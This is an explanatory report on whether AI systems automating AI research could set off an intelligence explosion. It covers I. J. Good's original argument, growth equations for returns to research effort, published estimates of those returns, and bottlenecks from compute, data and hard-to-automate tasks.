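# The intelligence explosion: how to judge whether rapid AI progress is coming and how to get through it safely

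## What an intelligence explosion is and how AI research could cause one

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Advances that would otherwise take years would arrive in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, when no computer could do anything resembling research. It now matters in practice because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, are trying to automate their own research and already leave most of their coding to AI.

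### The original argument and its gap

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

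In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a baby, and slightly more on one with that of a baby Newton. The builders would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

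The date was wrong, and the argument also leaves a gap, because its premises imply that each machine will design a better one but not how long that will take. Suppose the first AI-designed successor takes twelve months to develop, and each machine does research twice as fast as its predecessor. If each improvement is one and a half times as hard to find as the last, the second takes nine months and the third a little under seven. If each is three times as hard, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven. Both cases fit the premises, but progress speeds up in the first and keeps slowing down in the second.

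*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection formally. It quotes the 1965 passage and argues that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the process. Whether AI labour grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas depends on how AI research works.

### How developers make AI better today

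A developer builds a model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data on many thousands of chips. The main training run can last three months or more. A later stage, called post-training, brings out abilities such as using tools or reasoning at length. The data used to be mostly internet text and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and coding, developers now rely heavily on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts these problems and learns from the attempts that succeed.

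Training runs, running finished models and experiments all compete for compute, or computing power. Experiments are needed because researchers usually test a new idea on a small model before trying it in a large training run. The remaining input is research labour, meaning the people (and increasingly the AI systems) who come up with ideas, write code, design experiments and interpret results.

The researchers mostly produce better algorithms. Progress in these is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, the training compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a similar rate of roughly three times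 a year, and reports that compute in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the best models improve as if compute grew more than tenfold each year with no change in efficiency. The developer Anthropic informally estimates that post-training adds another factor of three.

Efficiency gains also make trained models cheaper to run. When GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, it cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that by early 2025, a faster model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about four cents for the same amount. If an AI system can do a researcher's job, halving the computing power it needs to run doubles the number of copies that the same chips can support, without anyone having to hire or train more people.

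Cunningham and colleagues call the simplest form of this cycle the core feedback loop. Human labour and AI capabilities together produce algorithmic improvements, which add to algorithmic efficiency. That efficiency combines with training compute to raise AI capabilities, which then help produce the next round of improvements. The strength of the loop is how much a given increase in one model's capabilities raises the capabilities of the next generation.

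### Three feedback loops

Better algorithms are only one way AI could speed up its own development. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, which run through software, chip technology and chip production. The loops differ mainly in how long an improvement takes to lead to more or better AI research.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data, code and working methods of AI development while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Developers can start using a faster way of running a model the same day. A new training method has to wait for the next training run, although developers can shorten the wait by doing more post-training on an existing model.

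In the chip-technology loop, AI systems design better chips, but factories must make the chips and data-centre operators must install them before any AI system can run on them. In the chip-production loop, AI systems, eventually with the help of robots, would build more chip factories, whose chips would run more AI systems, but each factory takes years to build and equip. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, group the two loops together and say that they typically depend on years-long cycles of manufacturing and construction.

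The software loop draws most of the attention partly because of its speed and partly because AI systems are improving quickly at this kind of work. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, point out that AI research is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own workflows well and have a strong commercial motive to automate them. Because the loop requires no new buildings, a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing.

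The case also rests on how large an AI research workforce could be. Frontier developers employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. To show that numbers matter, they argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

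Engineers have long used this kind of feedback by designing better computer chips with computers. But people still did most of the other work, so better tools sped up only part of the process. As AI systems take over more of the tasks in AI research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of it. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow this feedback: ideas get harder to find, compute and data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time.

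The three loops can also reinforce one another. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. These may relieve a shortage that would have stopped the software loop if it were running alone.

### What the words mean

Writers use the term "intelligence explosion" for different things, which explains some of their disagreements. Chan and colleagues use it in the ordinary sense, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter sense, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

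The shrinking steps in the earlier example show how research speed could, mathematically, become infinite in a finite time. Twelve months, nine months, six and three quarters and so on add up to forty-eight months, so an endless series of doublings would fit inside four years. But suppose that no step can take less than one month, because a training run needs at least that long. Once the steps shrink to a month, research speed doubles every month, which would still be an explosion by the ordinary definition, but it never becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a step the generation time and proves that growth to infinity requires the generation time to approach zero rapidly.

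Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes AI progress could literally become infinite. Proponents of the models claim only that a curve heading for infinity may fit actual AI progress over a very large range of capabilities before some limit takes over. The strict definition is therefore best read as describing a property of equations. Rejecting it as physically absurd gives no reason to doubt that ten years of progress could happen in one.

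Three other conditions are easy to confuse with an intelligence explosion. The first is the full automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use the more precise term "automatability" for the point at which AI systems can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because they were slow to change or regulation required it.

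Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, chips or any other outside input. Full automation does not guarantee this, as the series of eighteen and twenty-seven months shows. It is not strictly necessary either, because people could still do part of the work as long as progress did not depend on adding more of them.

An explosion in the ordinary sense can happen without self-sustaining acceleration. A developer that went from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions would get a burst of progress, and a big enough burst could fit several years of advances into months before diminishing returns slowed it. Self-sustaining acceleration could also be so gradual that nobody would call it an explosion for decades.

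Recursive self-improvement is the broadest term, and its meaning varies the most. Some writers reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses it for any process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, even if people still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. His definition is more convenient because it doesn't assume full automation or lasting gains, which have to be shown.

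### Sixty years of dispute

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on mechanising inductive inference, made the first attempt to put the argument into equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) supposed that artificial computer scientists would join the human ones and make computing power cheaper at an ever faster rate. The feedback in his model came from cheaper hardware, and his equations reached infinity within years. He warned that an infinity usually means the equations have broken down, and limited his own claim to a scientific community a hundred times as productive, which he compared to giving mankind relativity, cars, space travel and the fusion bomb in a single year. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the idea its popular name. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought it would create still more intelligent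 successors "on a still-shorter time scale". He also wrote that engineers might fail to automate increasingly complex chip design. Hardware progress would then level off, and the world would have very powerful machines but no runaway improvement.

The dispute over speed took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity once an AI system understood how to do AI theory the way human researchers do. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies and each invention helped with the next. He mainly objected to the idea of a "local" explosion, in which one small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big software innovation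 and gets far ahead of everyone else (Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as the effort going into making a system smarter divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) revived the gradualist side, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expected change to be gradual but still very fast by historical standards. He argued that slightly worse systems would come before any system capable of explosive self-improvement, and would already be transforming the economy.

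Since 2023 the argument has moved largely into economic models. Cunningham and colleagues trace this work to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues on automation and growth, and to a 2023 model by Davidson centred on compute. The models make Bostrom's ratio measurable, at least in principle, by expressing it in terms of how much extra research labour speeds up progress and how quickly ideas become harder to find. But their subject is narrower. Ord observes that many of them track the efficiency of AI systems, and so describe an explosion in the quantity of research labour with its quality held constant. He treats them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent. Today's candidates for an explosion are companies with thousands of staff and some of the largest computing facilities in the world, rather than the small team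 Hanson described.

The evidence doesn't yet settle how likely the acceleration is, or how fast and how large it would be. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, very roughly, that today's feedback loops are still too weak to sustain an acceleration but seem to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues judge on preliminary evidence that a software-driven explosion is possible. Planners have to decide what to do before there is a firm answer, because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some measures, such as agreements to share power after AI has overtaken people, are feasible only if work on them starts before the explosion does.

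## How to test whether AI research would keep speeding itself up

Fully automated AI research keeps speeding up only if the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists have long used an equation to compare the two in other fields, and several groups have applied it to AI.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation like this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. One way to measure A is by how many AI researchers of a given ability a fixed stock of chips can run. E is research labour, counted in effective researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast. If λ is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate others' work or have to wait for them. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly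 ideas get harder to find as software improves. The equation leaves out compute and data for simplicity.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the proportional improvement per month or year:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as software improves, because A^β keeps rising. Fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

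Under full automation, the researchers are the AI systems that the chips can run, so E is proportional to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is twice as much labour, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

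In the last section's two cases, each improvement was one and a half times or three times as hard to find as the one before. If λ is 1, r is about 1.7 in the first case and about 0.63 in the second.

Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Both versions cross 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5.

### What the equation predicts

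Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software halves the compute needed to train a model of given ability. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

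The table keeps β and the first doubling as they are in this example and changes only λ.

| λ | r | First four doublings (months) | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | about 17 months |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | about 3 years 5 months |
| 0.71 | 0.70 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4 | about 9 years |

In the last row, the AI workforce still doubles every time software quality doubles, but the difficulty rises faster. By the end of the nine years, the growth rate has fallen to less than a sixth of what it was at the start.

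The figure of 17 months is much less certain than the threshold. Progress accelerates if and only if r is above 1, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that it makes progress at most twice as fast. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The original example also can't be extended much past 17 months, because its doublings become so short that software quality reaches infinity at about 19 months.

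On the other hand, the example starts from today's pace, but the first fully automated workforce might be far larger than today's human one. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) guess that software would double every month or two at that point. A faster start would shorten every later step in proportion.

It also means progress could be rapid for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson take a case in which r is 0.7, λ is effectively 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings make software about thirty times as good in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with today's yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The sixth doubling would take more than four months and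 the seventh about six.

### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated AI company, so researchers estimate r from progress made by people. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort has grown, the extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of software quality, so r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

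Eth and Davidson base their main argument on this comparison. They expect full automation to bring an initial burst of progress, which then speeds up or fades depending on r. They find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies that r is above 1. Progress could then keep speeding up despite diminishing returns, even with a fixed stock of chips.

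Eth and Davidson's best evidence comes from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Epoch's median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also make a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4.

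These figures mostly leave out two kinds of progress: gains that developers make after the main training run, and new models' ability to do things that no earlier model could do at any price. Eth and Davidson think that each omission might justify up to doubling the estimate, which brings them to a range of roughly 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and an explosion driven by software alone would not. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values both below and above 1.

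Chan and colleagues take their more recent estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). The central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38, so those data are also compatible with progress that fades.

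For these estimates, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its estimated share of research spending. By this measure, effort grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which roughly tripled each year, so r is just under 1. Changing how effort is measured is therefore enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

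### Why the estimates may mislead

The most serious known error probably makes estimates of r too high. Computing power grew alongside research labour throughout the period the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Some software improvements also depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small ones when it uses little. Researchers may have kept finding easy improvements because each new scale of hardware opened up algorithms nobody had tried.

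Davidson gives a case where this matters. OpenAI measured progress on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch's method gave 9 months. If research effort grew equally fast in both cases, OpenAI's slower rate would lower Epoch's estimate of r from 1.4 to about 0.8. The two studies covered different years, which may explain part of the gap.

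Cunningham and colleagues show how misleading this could be in an extreme case. Suppose that better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. With compute fixed at 100 units, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles what the AI system can do, but any further improvement adds nothing. Data from a period of growing compute would never reveal the limit. The bias could also come partly from what developers chose to look for. While their stock of chips was growing, they had good reason to search for algorithms that worked best at large scale. With a fixed stock, they might search for different ones.

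Counts of papers and authors measure research effort imperfectly, and the error could go either way. For example, language models use a technique called residual connections, which owes much to work in computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people who contributed. The direction of the error depends on whether the missing group grew faster or slower than the group counted. Suppose software quality doubled three times while the number of authors in the field doubled twice, giving an r of 1.5. If the total number of contributors across all fields doubled only 1.5 times, the true r is 2. If it doubled three times, the true r is 1. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, counting only the companies would make r look too low, although academic ideas may matter less at the scale of today's largest models.

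Most estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one. Nobody knows how similar the returns to the two are. In image recognition, OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 for running. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite a doubling time of about eight months for training efficiency and 3.6 months for the amount of text a model can process per dollar. The faster rate suggests that the usual estimates of r may be too low, but part of it comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Counting only one kind of efficiency also leaves out gains that could add to the workforce, and most estimates leave out post-training as well. Both omissions lower the estimates of r.

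Gains in ability are the hardest to convert into a number of researchers. The equation counts a doubling of a system's ability as a doubling of the number of researchers. But even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability are worth more than the equation assumes, and the true r is higher. Ho and Whitfill point out that the estimate of r could also be too high, because past progress might look much slower if the equation measured it by intelligence instead of efficiency.

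Even an accurate value of r would leave doubts about the equation itself. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion could involve rates hundreds of times higher. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress immediately. In reality, some discoveries have to come before others and experiments take time, so the equation predicts progress that is too fast, especially when the workforce grows suddenly. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current level of software limits how much extra labour can achieve, but it is harder to fit to data.

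The value of r will also change over time, and it has to fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to be just above the capabilities of the first fully automated research systems, since humans are probably only the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible one. They also note that the sooner full automation arrives, the less r will have fallen by then.

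The evidence makes lasting acceleration plausible but doesn't show that it is more likely than not. The central estimates are mostly above 1, and several omissions suggest that they are too low. But the growth of compute may have inflated all of them, and a correction as large as the one in the ImageNet comparison could bring them down to 1 or below.

### A test for partly automated research

The equation above assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also applies while people still do some of it. They express each link in the process as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same.

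In the basic model, better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements along two paths. On the direct path, existing improvements change how hard the next ones are to find. The other path, the core feedback loop, runs through AI capabilities. The strength of each path is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of the two paths add up to more than 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If they add up to exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if they add up to less, progress slows.

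Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.2%. It also raises AI capabilities by 0.5%, and each 1% rise in capabilities speeds up discovery by 1.2%, which adds another 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6%. The total is 0.8%, and because this is less than 1%, progress slows. If AI systems later take over more of the research, so that each 1% rise in capabilities speeds up discovery by 2%, the total becomes 1.2% and progress accelerates, even if people still do part of the work.

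The test for full automation is a special case in which the direct path has a strength of 1 − β and the path through AI has a strength of λ. The total, 1 + λ − β, is what Ord calls r. Chan and colleagues' values give strengths of −0.01 for the direct path and 1.40 for the path through AI.

Higher revenue can add more paths by paying for chips and data. Because several stocks grow at once, the calculation must include how strongly each stock adds to the growth of every other. Cunningham and colleagues put these effects into a matrix and compare its dominant eigenvalue with 1. This eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops.

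The result holds only for the moment when someone measures the elasticities. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost only halves. Progress might pass the test for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The test also covers only the abilities that help with AI research. AI systems could keep getting better at optimising code while improving much more slowly at other work.

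Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold from the mathematics of stability. He defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which shows whether a small improvement leads to larger or smaller ones in later rounds of development. To calculate it, he multiplies how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity by the share of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. For the fully automated equation, with A on a logarithmic scale, this number is λ/β.

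Rapid progress alone doesn't show that the number is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or more human researchers speed up progress without changing the number, because they strengthen the feedback and the rising difficulty equally. When the number has just passed 1, progress may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

Testing each company separately could also miss acceleration that companies produce together. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own research, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's published ideas or tools. Neither would keep accelerating alone, but in Burtsev's model their combined number is 1.1.

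### Experiments that would give a firmer answer

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data and would now learn more from experiments. One set of experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Past studies inferred this from published models, in which algorithms and training data changed together, but an experimenter could vary them separately. If most of the gains came from training data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems might also learn to produce better data.

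They also suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many useful innovations each group finds. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips would limit progress less. Related experiments would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. Only a few companies could run these tests at the scale of the leading models.

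Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly vary how much research labour and compute each team receives. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour or, cheaper still, surveying research managers. The survey would ask how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, a growing AI workforce would probably run short of compute. The answers would only be opinions, though managers make these choices as part of their jobs.

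The companies already have some of the missing evidence. Estimating r properly requires knowing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found partial figures for staff and experiments, but none for running AI systems, which is what provides automated research labour.

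## How to judge what could hold the process back

Even if r is above 1, AI research could stop speeding up if it runs short of something that more AI researchers can't replace, such as compute, data, a human skill, or time for a step that can't be shortened. Some bottlenecks would lengthen every round of improvement by about the same proportion, which would delay an acceleration without ending it. Others would limit how fast research can go. Once research reached that limit, progress would slow down because ideas keep getting harder to find.

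### Compute for experiments

As an AI workforce grows on a fixed stock of chips, each researcher can run fewer experiments. The effect depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma):

F = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and a is the weight of compute. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and effort can grow without limit on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on effort, however much labour a company adds. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which has no ceiling.

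The table shows how many times effort rises when compute stays fixed and both inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A weak bottleneck would be hard to notice early. With ten times the labour, elasticities of substitution of 1 and 0.83 give similar results, although only 0.83 implies a ceiling on what adding more labour can achieve.

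Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for AI companies. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. A 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices was associated with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. This puts σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

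Their second calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to a company's largest training runs, so they need more compute as those runs grow. This gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

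The two answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Measured in experiments of that size, compute became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still spent a growing share on it, which suggests that labour couldn't easily replace it.

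Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling, and the margin of error includes values above and below 1.

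The difference matters because Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion in the stricter sense requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. An explosion in the ordinary sense would still be possible with a ceiling of, say, 32.

Sceptics at Epoch AI have borrowed an elasticity of about 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of roughly six times today's pace. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes the comparison in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that such studies often use data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates of the elasticity also tend to be higher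 over longer periods, perhaps because firms have time to redesign production around whatever they have most of. Fast AI systems might redesign research in days or weeks.

The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times faster.

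Davidson's main reply is that better software lets the same chips run more of the experiments that research needs. A sceptic can answer that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models stays the same. But Davidson notes that the world can run far fewer of these than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. He argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

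Small experiments can also reveal a lot about large models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a familiar design will scale is probably easier than judging a new one. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say more data is needed to settle the question.

Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply ceilings he finds implausibly low. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite compute bottlenecks. His argument relies on an untestable judgement about what an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do. It also gives compute and labour equal weight. Ho and Whitfill use research spending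 to give compute a weight of two-thirds, which lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.83 from 32 to about 8.

A single figure for labour also hides differences between kinds of research work. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, of which two lead to improvements. Once AI systems write code fast enough to keep the chips busy, faster coding adds nothing. But if better judgement about what to try raised the number of successes to ten, progress would be five times as fast on the same chips. Rapid gains in coding are therefore weak evidence that AI research can overcome a shortage of compute. It would be more useful to give many researchers the same problem and compute, then measure how much their results differ.

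### Training data

Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028. Demonstrations by human experts will also become less useful as AI systems overtake the experts.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that these shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it. Better software partly means getting the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Data quality is a harder problem. Companies have been improving it by drawing on human knowledge, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. To surpass the best human experts, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by learning from attempts that succeed.

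AI systems can learn much of AI research by trial and error, because they can quickly test a change to a training method and measure the difference. In biology, real-world feedback is often slower, noisier and more expensive. Some AI research has the same problem, since the value of a research direction may not be clear for months. Forethought accepts that there is far less data on judging research directions than on coding, and that this shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

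An automated workforce would also have trouble learning about its own inventions. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, because models still need many more examples than people do to learn something new. A company could have its AI systems generate the missing examples, but this would take time and compute.

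Forethought expects delays like these to lengthen each round of improvement by a similar proportion. If rounds of 12, 9 and 6.75 months each took 50% longer, they would last 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

The argument fails if the delay from data problems keeps growing. In this example, each round takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the acceleration would end if the factor by which data problems lengthen a round grew by a third each time. Forethought also concedes that forecasts based on past progress predict too fast a pace if much of that progress came from better data, which may be harder to produce once models surpass humans. The best evidence would come from testing whether models trained on checkable problems also get better at research decisions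 that nobody can check quickly.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose an improvement to AI software takes 100 hours of human work, and AI systems learn to do 90 hours' worth of it instantly. People still have to do the other ten hours, so the team can work at most ten times as fast, however good AI systems become at their part. The team reaches that speed only if everyone can switch to the remaining tasks.

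Now suppose each improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the last. If automation stays at 90%, the human part grows from 10 hours to 15, then 22.5, and reaches 114 by the seventh improvement. The company would then be making improvements more slowly than it did before automation.

The result changes if AI systems keep taking over more of the work. If the human share halves with each improvement, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the human part of the work falls from 10 hours to 7.5 and then 5.6. Progress keeps accelerating even though people are always needed. In this example, the human share has to shrink by more than a third each time to outweigh the rising difficulty.

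*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formal model of this race. It assumes that research consists of many complementary tasks, and that each 1% advance in technology reduces the share of tasks only people can do by a set percentage. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it tests only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

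Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which advances in one research field help others and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This goes beyond a software intelligence explosion, because the simulation also relies on the rest of the economy.

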